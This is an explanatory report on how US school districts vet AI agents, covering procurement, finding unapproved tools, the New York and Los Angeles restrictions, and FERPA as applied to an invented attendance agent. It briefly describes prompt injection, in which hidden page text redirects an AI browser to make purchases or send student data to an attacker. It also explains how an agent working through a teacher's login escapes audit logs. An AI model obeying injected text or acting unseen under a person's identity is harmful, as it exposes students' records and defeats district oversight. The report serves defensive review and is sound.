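# How School Districts Review AI Agents: Procurement and Student Privacy

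## How districts approve software, and what is different about an AI agent

In the United States, a school district is the public body that runs a group of public schools, buys their software and is responsible for their student records. Federal law and most vendor contracts call it a local education agency (LEA). Districts review software before staff may use it. The review mostly concerns student data, meaning information about an identifiable student, including anything a product creates or infers. Reviewers find out what data the vendor will hold, then have the vendor sign a data privacy agreement (DPA), a contract that limits what it may do with that data.

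AI agents fit this process less well. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that can act in other systems, such as by sending messages, editing records or submitting forms, rather than only producing text for a person to use. An agent could text the wrong parent even if its vendor kept every promise about storing and sharing data.

### Who decides, and in what order

There is no national procedure, but the processes that districts publish look fairly similar. *Testimony to the Vermont House Commerce Committee* (Wallis, 2026) describes the one at Mount Mansfield Unified Union School District, where Wallis directs the technology office. A teacher fills in a form explaining what students would do with the tool and what it offers that other tools don't. The district checks whether it can get a DPA from the vendor. Curriculum staff then judge the tool's teaching value, and someone checks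 the cost, including training and support, and whether the district already owns something similar. If the tool passes these checks, a few teachers pilot it before it goes to all students in the intended grades.

In Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools' *Non-Instructional Process*, requests for software that isn't used in teaching start with a department rather than a teacher. The district checks whether the product will work with its existing systems, collects the vendor's documents for a privacy and security review, and sends the terms of service and confidentiality agreements for legal approval. A pilot is optional. An attendance tool would probably take this route, since the people who want it work in an office.

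The technology office usually handles security and integration, while a privacy officer, where the district has one, works out what student data the vendor needs and why. A lawyer reviews the contract, and the purchasing office handles the purchase. The elected school board sets policy and the budget, and in many districts votes on contracts above a set amount, so cheap tools may never reach the board. Small districts give several of these jobs to one person or pay for help. Mount Mansfield pays a nonprofit cooperative an extra $1 per student per year to negotiate its data privacy agreements, have lawyers review them, and watch for changes in vendors' terms.

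The usual order is request, privacy and security review, DPA, purchase, launch and, eventually, renewal. One district's *IT Software & Platform Approval Policy* summarizes most of this sequence: "Request first. Review first. Purchase second. Deploy only after approval." Some details vary by district. At SAU 39, whose *Process for Software Approval* covers a group of New Hampshire schools, an assistant superintendent checks curriculum fit and budget before the technology director sees the request. This order makes sense because it can spare the district an unnecessary privacy review. CoSN's *Building a Privacy and Security Technology Vetting Program*, a guide from the association of school technology leaders, advises districts not to spend time on the privacy practices of a product they will reject on price or curriculum anyway.

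Renewal is the last step, and it matters because a product could change a great deal between full reviews unless something else prompts an earlier one. The sample DPA that Wallis gave the legislators runs for three years, and many of Mount Mansfield's purchase contracts run for three or five.

CoSN's guide offers twelve sample questions for reviewers to ask, which CoSN describes as only a start. They cover the legal basis for sharing student data, which data the service needs, where it comes from, what each element is for, which subprocessors (other companies that handle the data for the vendor) receive it, and how long the vendor keeps it. Others deal with security, commercial use, age limits, deletion and changes to the contract. None covers what the product can send or change, which is reasonable for most of the software that districts buy, since the main risk there is to the data.

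Some districts have begun to ask vendors for more information. *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that New York City now requires vendors to disclose what their AI tools can do, and that Pennsylvania's education department tells schools to keep a human "in the loop" when they use a tool for grading or discipline. An absence code is not a grade or a punishment, but enough unexcused absences can lead to a truancy notice. Carol Birks, the superintendent in Allentown, Pennsylvania, told Sequeira that responsibility for these decisions still falls "entirely back on the individual school district".

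### Why free tools slip past

Purchasing is the hardest step for staff to avoid, because someone has to pay the invoice. If the purchasing office won't pay without a signed DPA, the privacy review happens even if the teacher forgot to ask for one. Free tools have no invoice, so they don't go through this check.

Some districts have a separate review process for free or low-cost software. Jordan School District's *Student Data Privacy Purchasing & Vetting Process* sends requests for software priced from $0 to $1,999 through a student data privacy website. For more expensive software, the purchasing office adds the data privacy agreement (DPA) to the contract negotiation. Another district's *Submit Software for Review* page has a form for free services only, and requests for paid services go to the principal as budget items. Both processes cover free tools on paper, but they depend on teachers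 choosing to file a request for a tool that already works.

AI companies have made it easy for school staff to start using software without district approval. In July 2026 Anthropic launched a free version of its assistant Claude for school staff, who verify themselves with a school email address and proof of their job. Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude for Teachers* tells administrators that "there's nothing a district needs to provision". Langreo (2026) reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned* that the company's launch material suggested teachers could upload rosters, diagnostic data and attendance. Mark Racine, a former technology leader for Boston's schools, objected that the company had skipped district leaders. Amelia Vance of the Public Interest Privacy Center said that under FERPA, the main federal law on student records, teachers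 can very rarely consent to such sharing themselves.

On August 28, Anthropic updated *Claude for Teachers*, replacing those examples with de-identified ones and explaining that using identifiable student information requires authorization from the school or district. The same day, it opened a separate offering for schools and districts, described in *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026). This offering came six weeks after the one for teachers, and individual teachers can still sign up on their own.

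### Storing, writing and acting

Suppose a student misses school on Tuesday and nobody calls in. Three kinds of product could help the attendance clerk, and they differ in what they do with the data.

| Kind of product | What it reads | What it produces | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores records | The teacher's attendance entry and the guardian contacts on file | A list of absent students | Only what staff enter; the clerk calls home and edits the absence code |
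| Generates text for a person | The absence, the student's name and the family's language | A draft message to the guardian | Nothing; the clerk decides whether to send it, and edits the code |
| Acts | Attendance, guardian contacts and the parent's reply | Messages that it sends itself | The absence code, and what the family believes the school has said |

The first row is the student information system, the district's main database of enrolment, attendance, grades and family contacts. For the second row, a clerk could use almost any chatbot. Some text generators also respond directly to families. PowerSchool, which makes a widely used student information system, sells an assistant that answers parents' questions, such as how many absences a child has had this year. A wrong answer could mislead a parent, but it would not change the attendance record.

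The third row has an action-taking feature, meaning any function that starts, changes or carries out an action on a user's behalf. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), a model agreement from a teacher-training initiative linked to the American Federation of Teachers, makes nearly the same distinction. It separates AI that can initiate, approve, transmit, modify or execute actions from AI "only generating informational output".

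Some school software already sends parents automatic messages, so the ability to send them doesn't fully distinguish an AI agent. San Francisco's schools have an auto-dialer that calls and emails families about unexcused absences without a staff member submitting a list, as SFUSD's *How do I find information about the SchoolMessenger daily attendance absence notifications* explains. The dialer follows a fixed rule (attendance code "A" triggers a notice), which a reviewer can read before approving it. An agent chooses what to do based on the situation, including whatever a parent writes back, so a reviewer can learn much less from its settings about what it will do.

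Some products are close to the boundary between text generators and agents. Google's *Make Gemini more helpful and relevant to your teaching goals* (2026) announced that the Gemini assistant can work inside Google Classroom and update assignment titles across several classes, but only in draft. It cannot post an assignment or enter a grade. A teacher still has to take those steps, so the assistant is mostly a text generator. Google could change that limit in a later release, and the feature is on by default for education customers.

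### Agents that schools can already get

Edia's attendance software is the closest real product to the third row. It texts a family when an absence appears, handles the conversation and logs the reason in the student information system. Government Technology's *AI-Powered Software Addresses Chronic Absenteeism in K-12* reported that the tool changes an absence to "excused" once a parent gives a reason and any needed documentation. If the parent doesn't answer, or mentions something like bullying, the tool flags the conversation for staff.

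Salt Lake City's schools are introducing Edia this school year. Conley (2026), in *Edia Implementation and Attendance Communication*, told principals that parents' replies go to school staff and that attendance records change according to what the parents write. A principal could not tell from that description whether the software or a clerk edits the records. The difference matters little in a review of stored data, since the same information ends up in the same place, but it is one of the first things a reviewer would want to know when assessing what actions the software takes.

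Conley's memo also states that clerks must clear flagged messages every day, because Edia sends a family nothing more until someone removes the flag. If a clerk is out for a week and no one else removes the flags, the families whose replies seemed to need attention stop getting messages, a risk that a list of data fields would not show.

Agents are also turning up inside products that districts approved long ago:

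- Google's *Now available* (2025) introduced Workspace Studio, where users describe a task in plain language and get an agent that can work across Gmail, Drive and Sheets. It launched on December 3, 2025, and reached customers on Google's slower release schedule from March 2026. The education editions include it, though users under 18 cannot create agents with Gemini or use AI-powered steps. In a later post, Google imagined a teacher's agent filing signed permission slips from email and updating the class roster.
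- Canvas, a learning platform, has an agent that works through more than 500 of the platform's programming interfaces. Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas* contrasts it with AI tools that draft or suggest and leave the user to do the rest. Instructors could have it from March 11, 2026, once an administrator had switched it on, and Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes* (2026) list student communications among its tasks.
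- Microsoft's *Built for the complexity of education* (2026), from August, promotes classroom agents that work across a teacher's existing systems, and says that Microsoft 365 Copilot lets institutions hand multi-step work to agents.

The Canvas case shows how a free feature can bypass the purchasing office even when the product itself went through a full review. Instructure charged nothing extra for the agent at first, so a district that already had Canvas could turn it on without buying anything. Free US access to the premium AI features ended on July 31, 2026, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Canvas IgniteAI*. Some districts' purchasing offices may have first learned of the agent when the bill arrived.

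General-purpose agents are the hardest to define because the maker doesn't decide what they are for. Claude for Teachers includes Cowork, an agent that can repeat a task on a schedule. In Anthropic's example, the task runs every school day at 4pm, while the teacher drives home. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026) reports over 300,000 educators and staff in the company's district partnerships, and OpenAI expects AI to take on more multi-step work. The teacher version of ChatGPT already includes apps, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teachers*.

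The same companies' other products are moving further in that direction. THE Journal's *Redesigned Microsoft Copilot Will Build Apps and Work on Its Own* (2026) described an agent that keeps working after its user logs off. A week later, THE Journal's *OpenAI Intros Dots, AI Agents that Continue Working Between User Conversations* (2026) covered agents that run on their own cloud computers and use connected applications between conversations. Neither product is specifically for schools, but a connector (a link that lets an agent read from or write to another system) could make either one a school agent in practice.

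### An invented district and its attendance agent

An invented district and agent make it easier to follow a review from start to finish. The district has 12,000 students and one privacy officer, and it is considering an attendance agent. The agent reads attendance records and guardian contacts, decides which families to contact, sends them texts and emails, and changes an absence code when a parent replies. Edia shows that such an agent is plausible.

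The vendor could give the privacy officer good answers to all twelve of CoSN's questions. For example, the agent might need only a few kinds of data, which the vendor encrypts, doesn't sell and deletes on request. But a student who skipped school could still use a parent's phone to answer the agent's text with "she's sick", and the agent would change the attendance code to excused. The record would then be wrong, even though nobody had stolen or leaked any data.

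In *The Agent Problem*, Potkalitsky argues that most school AI policies were built for chatbots, where the exchange is bounded and visible, while an agent depends on continuing access to a person's files and accounts. Potkalitsky still holds that a framework that protects student data from a chatbot will also protect it from an agent. That seems right for the data, and asking what the agent can reach is a sensible start, because an agent can't change a record it can't open. But the attendance agent needs access to the absence codes to do its job, and limiting its access to those codes would not have stopped the false excuse.

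Throwing out the old review would be just as wrong. CoSN's guide already allows districts to approve a product only with certain features turned off, which is useful for controlling an agent. The privacy officer also has limited time, and many districts already know how to run the existing process. Districts still have to work out which parts of a review designed for stored data work for software that takes actions.

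## Finding the tools and agents already in use

A review starts with a request, so the district won't find software that staff already use without approval (often called shadow IT) unless it looks for it. An inventory therefore comes before any decision about a new agent. In the invented district, the privacy officer could spend weeks on the attendance agent's contract while a clerk in one school was already running a free agent on the same records.

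For each tool, the inventory should record who uses it, which account they use, what student data it can reach, and whether it can send or change anything. It should also record whether new features in approved products can do either.

### How much there is to find

Lightspeed Systems' *2026 EdTech App Report* (2026) gives an average of 2,744 applications per district in the 2025–26 school year, up from 2,645 the year before and 2,000 in 2022–23. Lightspeed sells web filters and app-tracking software, and the figures come from its customers' networks. Instructure, which also sells a tracking product, found an average of 2,982 tools per district in 2024–25, a rise of nearly 9% (eSchool News, 2025). According to Instructure's *The EdTech Top 40*, the data ran from September 2024 to May 2025 and covered more than 3.7 million students and 546,000 educators. Instructure's average is over 300 tools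 higher than Lightspeed's for the same school year, probably because the two companies have different customers and count slightly different things.

Either number of tools is too many for one privacy officer to review. At ten minutes each, 2,744 tools would take about 457 hours, or more than eleven working weeks. Lightspeed estimates that only 10% of apps get regular use. Ignoring the rest is reasonable for most software but risky for agents, because a scheduled agent can run every day without anyone opening it.

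Lightspeed also detected 406 new AI apps during the year. It reports that most had no formal district approval, but its notes on method explain how it detected the apps, not how it checked their approval.

Surveys agree that most teachers have used AI, but the percentages depend on what the pollster counts. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 545 teachers from April 27 to May 5, 62% had used AI to help with their work. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) puts the figure at 85% for the 2024–25 school year. Its survey of about 800 teachers, conducted for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, counted uses such as adaptive testing that a teacher may not have chosen. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) covers a poll of 11,500 people worldwide by TPT, an online marketplace for educators. About a fifth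 of the respondents were administrators or support staff. In a survey by Microsoft, which sells AI to schools, about a third of teachers and more than half of education leaders reported using AI every day (EdTech Magazine, 2026).

In the Ipsos poll, 41% of teachers who had used AI had used it to communicate with parents or write reports. That is about a quarter of all teachers. The poll did not include attendance clerks, whose work is closer to what the attendance agent would do.

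None of those percentages measures unapproved use, but the Ipsos data allow a rough estimate of something close to it. Only 44% of teachers said their school provides AI software for them. Even if all of them had used AI, another 18% of all teachers must have used it without knowing of any school-provided tool. Some of that 18% may have used a free tool that the district had approved. Each figure has a margin of error of five points, so the true number could be much lower or higher. The estimate also leaves out any teachers who use other tools alongside one their school provides.

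Many teachers may not know that they need approval. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports on a survey of 2,069 public school teachers that Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation ran in February and March 2026. Only 18% had received formal guidance from administrators on using AI, and 34% had received no guidance at all. By contrast, 79% of the 607 technology leaders surveyed from January to March for CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* said that their district has AI guidelines. (CoSN's partners on the survey included Lightspeed and CDW Education, a technology seller.) The samples differ, and some guidelines are mainly about students, but a lot of guidance seems never to reach teachers.

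### Where to look

Districts already hold most of the records they need, and each kind has large gaps.

| Where to look | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on logs | Which applications staff opened with their district login, and when | Tools with their own passwords, personal accounts, and whatever happened after the login |
| Third-party access in Google or Microsoft accounts | Outside apps that staff have connected, and what each may read or change | Apps connected to personal accounts or directly to other systems, and agents that Google or Microsoft build in |
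| Browser extension lists | Extensions in the browsers that the district manages | Home computers, unmanaged browsers, and AI browsers, which are separate programs |
| Web filter logs | Sites that district devices and networks contacted, including free tools | Phones on mobile data, personal computers at home, and AI features inside an approved site |
| Purchasing-card records | Paid subscriptions, including small monthly ones | Free tools, subscriptions that staff pay for themselves, and features added to an existing license |
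| Staff surveys | Use on personal accounts and devices, and what people use each tool for | Tools that staff forget, don't recognize as AI or don't want to admit to |

Third-party access is probably the best place to start looking for agents. When a teacher connects an app to a Google or Microsoft account, a consent screen lists the permissions the app requests. If the teacher accepts, the app gets a token, a digital key that lets it into the account without the password. Some tokens keep working for months, even while the teacher is logged off. An administrator can see which apps have this access, who granted it, and each app's permission scope, meaning what it is technically allowed to read or change. An app that can send email as the teacher needs attention before one that can only read a calendar. The privacy officer could sort the apps this way and have a short list of likely agents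 within a day or so. Both companies also let administrators require approval before staff connect new apps.

The scope shows only what an app could do, so the privacy officer would still have to ask the teacher what it has done. The list also contains old, unused connections, which are worth removing anyway because their keys may still work.

Web filter logs cover more tools but show less about each one. A log might show that a laptop contacted an AI company's site 200 times on Monday without showing whether the user was planning a lesson or texting parents. The logs also miss activity outside the district's networks and devices, where SFUSD warns its staff that access to AI tools may be different.

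Comparing the records can reveal more than reading each one alone. Suppose a clerk in the invented district uses a free agent on a work laptop through a personal account. The filter log would show the agent's website, but the sign-on logs, the access list and the card records would show nothing. That mismatch suggests that people are using personal accounts, and the privacy officer would then have to ask them directly.

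A staff survey that asks "Do you use AI agents?" would miss many of the agents in use. CoSN found that 25% of technology leaders had never heard the term "agentic AI", and only 36% said they could explain or define it. Office staff are unlikely to know it better. A better question is "Does any software send messages, change records or submit forms for you?", though even that could miss a new feature in a familiar product. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 24% of teachers said that AI had automatically appeared in an education tool they were already using.

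### When an agent looks like the teacher

An agent that works inside a teacher's browser is the hardest kind to find. Suppose a teacher logs in to the student information system. The system leaves a session cookie in the browser, a small file that marks later requests as part of the same login. Later that day, the teacher asks the browser's agent to change three absences to excused. The agent clicks the same buttons a person would, and its requests carry the same cookie.

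The student information system receives those requests from the teacher's account and usually from the same internet address. The description the browser sends of itself may also look ordinary, because AI browsers such as ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity Comet share most of their underlying code with Chrome. The audit log, the protected record of who or what did each action and when, lists the teacher as having changed three codes. Two-step login doesn't help because the teacher has already completed it.

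Thirty edits in a minute may be a clue that an agent made them, although a person using a bulk-edit button can produce the same pattern. An inventory of the software installed on a district laptop would reveal the AI browser but not which clicks the agent made. An agent that connects through its own access token is easier to trace because its requests can carry the app's name, and a separate account makes its actions even easier to distinguish from a person's. Without a separate token or account, if a parent disputes an excused absence, the log shows the change under the name of a teacher who may not remember making it.

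Plymouth-Canton Community Schools, a Michigan district, told staff in a notice that teachers and students should not use AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, for school-related business. Nobody may install them on school devices, and the rule also covers teachers' own computers when used for school work. Students, including those who bring their own devices, must log in to Chrome instead.

One reason the notice gives is that the district has a DPA with Google but none with the makers of the AI browsers. Another is that those browsers can read and remember the pages a user visits, which may include grades or special education plans. The notice also warns about prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a message, page or file as an instruction. In its example, a student asks the browser to summarize a page, and hidden text on that page gets the agent to do something else.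 According to the notice, such an agent could make purchases or send sensitive data from the student's account to an attacker.

The first two reasons fit the usual privacy review. The third is about actions, and a DPA wouldn't remove it. Requiring Chrome doesn't fully remove it either, because Chrome can also run agents through extensions or Google's own features. The rule works only as long as the district controls both. According to the notice, the district manages Chrome's extensions, which covers a good part of the problem on school accounts. On a teacher's own laptop, the district mostly has to trust the teacher to follow the rule.

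### What districts do about the tools they find

Districts that find an unapproved tool can block it, approve it, offer an alternative, or encourage staff to disclose the tools they use. Blocking is the quickest option. It applies to a whole website or app, so it suits a tool that the district doesn't want at all, but it is much less useful against one unwanted feature of a site that everyone needs. According to Lightspeed's figures, 7% of districts block ChatGPT, while 74% block Brainly, a homework-help site.

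Denver blocked one AI tool and approved others in its place. In January 2026 Denver Public Schools (2026) told families that it would block students' access to ChatGPT on school-issued devices and the district's network. Chalkbeat's *Denver schools blocking students' access to ChatGPT over concerns about group chats* (2026) reports that the district instead uses Google Gemini, which deputy superintendent Tony Smith called more compatible with its monitoring system and privacy rules. The district also uses MagicSchool, an AI tool made for education. Accounts differ on whether the block covered staff. NewsNation's *Denver Public Schools blocks ChatGPT over safety, data concerns* quotes an official who said it did, but the district's own notice, which is better evidence of what it had decided by then, says that a committee would discuss staff access later that month.

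A substitute helps only if it does the job people wanted done. A teacher who used ChatGPT to draft quizzes can probably switch to Gemini easily. A clerk whose agent sorts parents' replies and updates a spreadsheet may not accept a chatbot instead, because the clerk would have to go back to doing that work by hand. The privacy officer should find out what the tool was doing before choosing its replacement.

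Staff may also avoid review because it takes months, a problem that faster approval would address. CoSN found that 86% of districts have some process for approving free tools and 56% have a set way of adding to an approved list, but those numbers don't show how long staff wait. District 128's *AI in D128* lists Gemini and Canva's AI as approved staff tools and keeps a separate group of "exploratory" tools for professional learning. A district could use a category like this to let staff try a tool quickly with no student data. For agents, it would also need to require that the tool can't send messages or change records, because an agent that emails parents could pass a quick check that only covers data.

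Any such list has to make clear what a tool's inclusion means. Chicago Public Schools publishes age and consent rules for well-known AI tools and warns that listing a tool there doesn't mean the district has approved it. The district covers approval in a separate section, so a busy teacher could easily mistake a listed tool for an approved one.

An amnesty would give staff a few weeks to report what they use without being punished. It could reveal personal accounts that don't appear in logs, and it would cost little. The district should promise only not to discipline staff, because uploading something like a class roster may still create legal duties for the district. Staff would also need to trust that a useful tool won't be blocked as soon as they report it, so an amnesty probably works best alongside a fast approval process.

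### The New York City and Los Angeles restrictions

On September 2, 2026, the country's two largest districts went much further than blocking single tools. New York City announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI, along with a new policy on screen time. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of enrollment, according to Klein's *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (2026). It covers children from the city's program for two-year-olds through eighth grade. High school students may still use AI for specific purposes, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

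Los Angeles's restriction covers a wider range of ages, extending to every grade for the 2026–27 school year, but it applies to district devices. Previously, students aged 13 or older could use approved AI tools after completing digital citizenship lessons and reviewing the district's rules, K-12 Dive reported. Senior administrators made the change on their own authority, citing the spirit of a June school board vote to limit screen time. Board members learned of the change at a committee meeting, according to Education Week (2026). A committee will recommend rules for later years, News From The States reported.

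Both restrictions apply to students. *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* contrasts students with staff in its title. In separate guidance issued in March, the New York City Department of Education (2026) had recommended AI for tasks such as scheduling and first drafts of "non-sensitive communications". The guidance prohibits uses including grading, counseling and behavioral monitoring. A staff-run attendance agent that texts parents would fall outside both cities' student restrictions, even though it acts on student records.

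Supporters of the restrictions worry about privacy and about students' ability to think for themselves. A majority of New York's City Council had asked for a two-year pause on those grounds. Fairplay, a child advocacy group, called the one-year version "a step in the right direction" that still raised serious concerns (Fortune, 2026). In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University points out that AI's effects on students are largely untested, and hopes that a moratorium will give people time to work out how to build safe products for schools. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, thinks that restrictions can push companies to remove their worst features.

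The main objection in the same article is practical. Victor Lee of Stanford University told Klein that generative AI is now part of so many products that it is "hard to disentangle". It is used in slide design, translation for students learning English, and programs that read text aloud. Google also puts AI summaries above search results by default, and Los Angeles responded by telling students not to interact with them. Clancy called it "a lazy argument" that schools shouldn't try because AI is everywhere. Jones supports turning off the worst student features but would prefer that schools or communities set the rules, rather than a whole district of that size. If the tools work, restricting them would also limit what students learn. Axios reports that some studies have found learning gains from personalized AI tutors, while other research links AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical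 thinking.

Clancy's reply is fair, since a partial ban can still remove the chatbots that most worry parents, but Lee's point matters more for an inventory. Before a district can enforce a ban on a kind of technology, someone has to decide which features of thousands of products the ban covers, and the district needs a good list of those features.

### Whether any response reduces unapproved use

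No one seems to have published a before-and-after measure of unapproved use for any of these responses. Both cities have tried bans before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it on district devices and networks the next month, according to Tech Policy Press. New York dropped its ban that May. Nationally, the share of schools with teachers using generative AI rose from 6% in 2022 to 90% in 2025, mostly without any coordinated policy, according to a survey of more than 1,200 principals summarized by the Becker Friedman Institute. Because these figures are national, they can't show what effect the bans had in the districts that had them.

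Other evidence is indirect. CoSN surveyed 400 technology leaders about privacy (THE Journal, *For Ed Tech Leaders, Student Data Privacy Is Critical*, 2025), with funding from the Gates Foundation (CoSN, *2025 National Student Data Privacy Report*, 2025). Education Week (2025) reported that 77% said their district had a process for vetting technology, but only 55% said teachers knew about it and used it. Having a process doesn't guarantee that teachers use it. Lightspeed classifies 82% of the security-related web requests that its filters blocked as attempts to get around filtering. This suggests that many students try, but the figure excludes successful attempts and provides little information about staff.

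Web filter logs are also a poor way to judge a block, because successful visits to the blocked site will almost always fall on the district's network, even if every teacher switches to using it over a phone's data connection. The invented district could learn more by surveying staff anonymously before and after a change. If it first offered an approved substitute in half its schools and asked staff in all of them the same questions, it could compare schools with and without the substitute, a comparison the published evidence doesn't provide.

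## Applying federal privacy law to an agent

Once the privacy officer knows what staff already use, the district must determine whether it may legally give the attendance agent student records. Three federal laws are relevant. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers the records that schools keep. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers data that companies collect online from children under 13, and the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA) covers surveys and similar questioning of students. FERPA matters most for an attendance agent, and state law adds further duties.

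FERPA gives parents the right to see their children's education records. It also bars schools from releasing those records without a parent's written consent, with many exceptions. An education record is one that directly relates to a student and is maintained by the district or someone acting for it. The Department of Education's *FERPA* page reprints the detailed regulations and lists no amendment after December 2011.

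The FERPA statute and regulations are binding. The Department's guidance has less force, but it shows how the Department, which enforces FERPA, interprets the law. For questions these sources don't answer, a district mostly has to rely on lawyers' opinions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026) explains that courts don't routinely interpret FERPA because parents can't sue under it. The Department also wrote the rules long before AI agents existed, and some questions that agents raise have no settled answer.

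### The school official exception

Asking the families of 12,000 students for written consent would be slow, and the agent would have to skip every family that didn't answer. Districts can release some basic facts, such as a student's name and grade level, as "directory information" if they give parents notice and a chance to opt out. But that won't help here, because directory information includes "dates of attendance" but not daily attendance records.

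Districts usually rely on the school official exception, which lets them share education records with a contractor without parental consent if the arrangement meets the conditions in 34 CFR 99.31(a)(1).

| Condition | What the regulations require | The attendance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional service, (i)(B)(1) | The vendor does a job for which the district would otherwise use employees | Meets this easily, since clerks already call home and edit absence codes |
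| Direct control, (i)(B)(2) | The district directly controls how the vendor uses and maintains education records | Needs at least a contract; it is unclear how far control must extend to the agent's decisions |
| Use and redisclosure, (i)(B)(3) and 99.33(a) | The vendor uses the records only for the purpose for which it received them, and doesn't pass them on without consent or another legal basis | Depends on who supplies the AI model and what else the vendor does with parents' replies |
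| Legitimate educational interest, (i)(A) | The district has determined that the vendor has a legitimate educational interest in the records | Covers attendance and guardian contacts, but probably not grades or discipline |
| Limited access, (ii) | The district uses reasonable methods to keep school officials to the records in which they have that interest | Fairly easy if the agent has its own account, and hard if it borrows a teacher's |

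The school official exception can apply to a "contractor, consultant, volunteer, or other party", and the regulations define a party as an individual, agency, institution or organization. Software is none of these, so the school official is the vendor, and the agent is a tool the vendor runs.

The district itself must also have outsourced the job. A teacher who connects a free AI agent to the class roster hasn't made that decision on the district's behalf, even if the agent does useful work. A DPA can be evidence that the district made the decision, and the standard national agreement includes a clause on school officials. The vendor still has to meet the conditions in practice.

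Districts that use the exception must tell parents every year how they decide who counts as a school official. If the hypothetical district's notice mentions only employees, the privacy officer should have it corrected before the agent starts texting families.

The redisclosure limits will probably need more attention for an agent than for an ordinary database. The attendance vendor may send each parent's reply to another company's AI model, which would make that company a subprocessor. Under section 99.33(b), a vendor may pass records on, on the district's behalf, if the further disclosure fits one of FERPA's exceptions. This would most likely be the school official exception again, so the model supplier would have to meet the same conditions as the vendor.

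Using the replies to train a model is harder to justify. According to the Congressional Research Service, vendors generally can't use records for purposes other than the one they received them for. That seems to rule out training a general-purpose model on families' messages. Vendors may use properly de-identified data more freely, but parents' messages are hard to de-identify. A message such as "She's at her grandfather's funeral in Ogden" could identify a student even without her name.

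### Whether direct control covers the agent's conduct

FERPA's direct control requirement clearly applies to a vendor that wants to sell guardians' phone numbers. It is less clear whether the requirement applies to an agent that excuses an absence because the student answered a text meant for a guardian.

The regulation requires control "with respect to the use and maintenance of education records". On a narrow reading, this covers only who may see the data, for what purpose, and how long the vendor keeps it. The Department's guidance supports that reading. In 2014 the Department advised that a contract, or in some cases a vendor's terms of service, can establish direct control. Standard terms of service rarely cover how a product should handle a particular case, so the Department was probably not thinking of day-to-day supervision.

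On a broader reading, the agent's actions count as using and maintaining records. The agent uses a phone number and an attendance entry when it texts a guardian. Changing an absence code counts as maintaining the record, because maintenance normally includes keeping a record accurate. The district would then need to control which codes the agent may change and on what evidence.

The broader reading seems better for code changes because it fits the ordinary meaning of "maintenance". It would still not cover some of the agent's conduct, such as sending a rude or badly translated message that uses the right data and goes to the right parent.

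A contract might satisfy either reading, but that would not show whether the agent makes good decisions. The district could avoid most of the argument by setting the rules for code changes itself and keeping the ability to switch the agent off, which would be good evidence of control under either reading.

### An agent on a teacher's login

Suppose the district lets the agent use a teacher's account instead of giving it a separate one. The teacher has 140 students and can open their grades, discipline notes and special education plans. The agent needs only the day's absences and the guardians' contact details.

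The regulations don't mention shared logins, but nothing in them lets the agent see a record just because the teacher may. The teacher and the vendor are separate school officials, and each needs its own legitimate educational interest. Under Department guidance, an official has that interest if they need to review the record to do their job. The regulations define disclosure to include permitting access. If the agent opened a special education plan by mistake and sent the page to the vendor's servers, the district would probably have disclosed the plan to the vendor, and the teacher's need to read it would not justify the disclosure.

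The duty to limit access also favors giving the agent an account with narrow permissions, which a district can defend much more easily than an instruction to the agent. A district without technical controls may rely on an administrative policy, but the policy has to be effective. If the policy were simply to tell the agent to read only attendance, the district would have trouble showing that it worked, because the student information system would log everything under the teacher's name.

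FERPA probably won't require the district to keep a better log, either. Schools must generally record who has obtained access to a student's records, but the Congressional Research Service notes that disclosures to school officials appear to be exempt. The hypothetical district could therefore comply with FERPA without knowing which files the agent had opened.

### Who receives the agent's messages

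A text about an absence is itself a disclosure from an education record. FERPA allows a school to send it to the parent of a student under 18 without written consent, but an agent that takes every name from a contact list could easily go wrong:

- **Emergency contacts:** A parent, under FERPA, can be a guardian or someone acting as a parent when there isn't one. A neighbor who agreed to pick the student up in an emergency usually isn't either of these.
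- **Custody orders:** Either parent has full rights unless a court order, state statute or legally binding document specifically removes them. If the order is in a paper file in the school office, the agent won't know about it.
- **Students who have turned 18:** FERPA rights pass from the parents to the student at 18, even if the student is still in high school. The school can still inform parents who claim the student as a dependent for tax purposes, but someone has to check.

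Section 99.31(c) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also requires districts to use reasonable methods to confirm the identity of parents and others to whom they disclose identifiable information from education records. A phone number that a guardian confirmed at enrollment is probably enough for a short absence notice. It protects less in a conversation, because whoever is holding the phone could ask how many days the student has missed this year.

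The authentication rule applies to people who receive information, so it is of limited use against a false excuse. When a student uses a parent's phone to text "she's sick", the agent might reveal nothing that the student isn't allowed to know. The rule does not require the agent to check who wrote the message before acting on it.

### When the agent's output becomes an education record

FERPA's definition of a record covers information recorded in any way, including on computer media. The agent's output is therefore an education record if it directly relates to a student and the district or vendor maintains it. Output kept on the vendor's servers can qualify because the vendor acts for the district.

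The absence code is clearly an education record. Stored conversations with parents almost certainly are too, and so is a saved inference such as "likely to be skipping school" next to a student's name. A log line showing that the agent changed one student's code at 10:42 probably qualifies, but one showing that the text service was down for an hour does not relate to any particular student.

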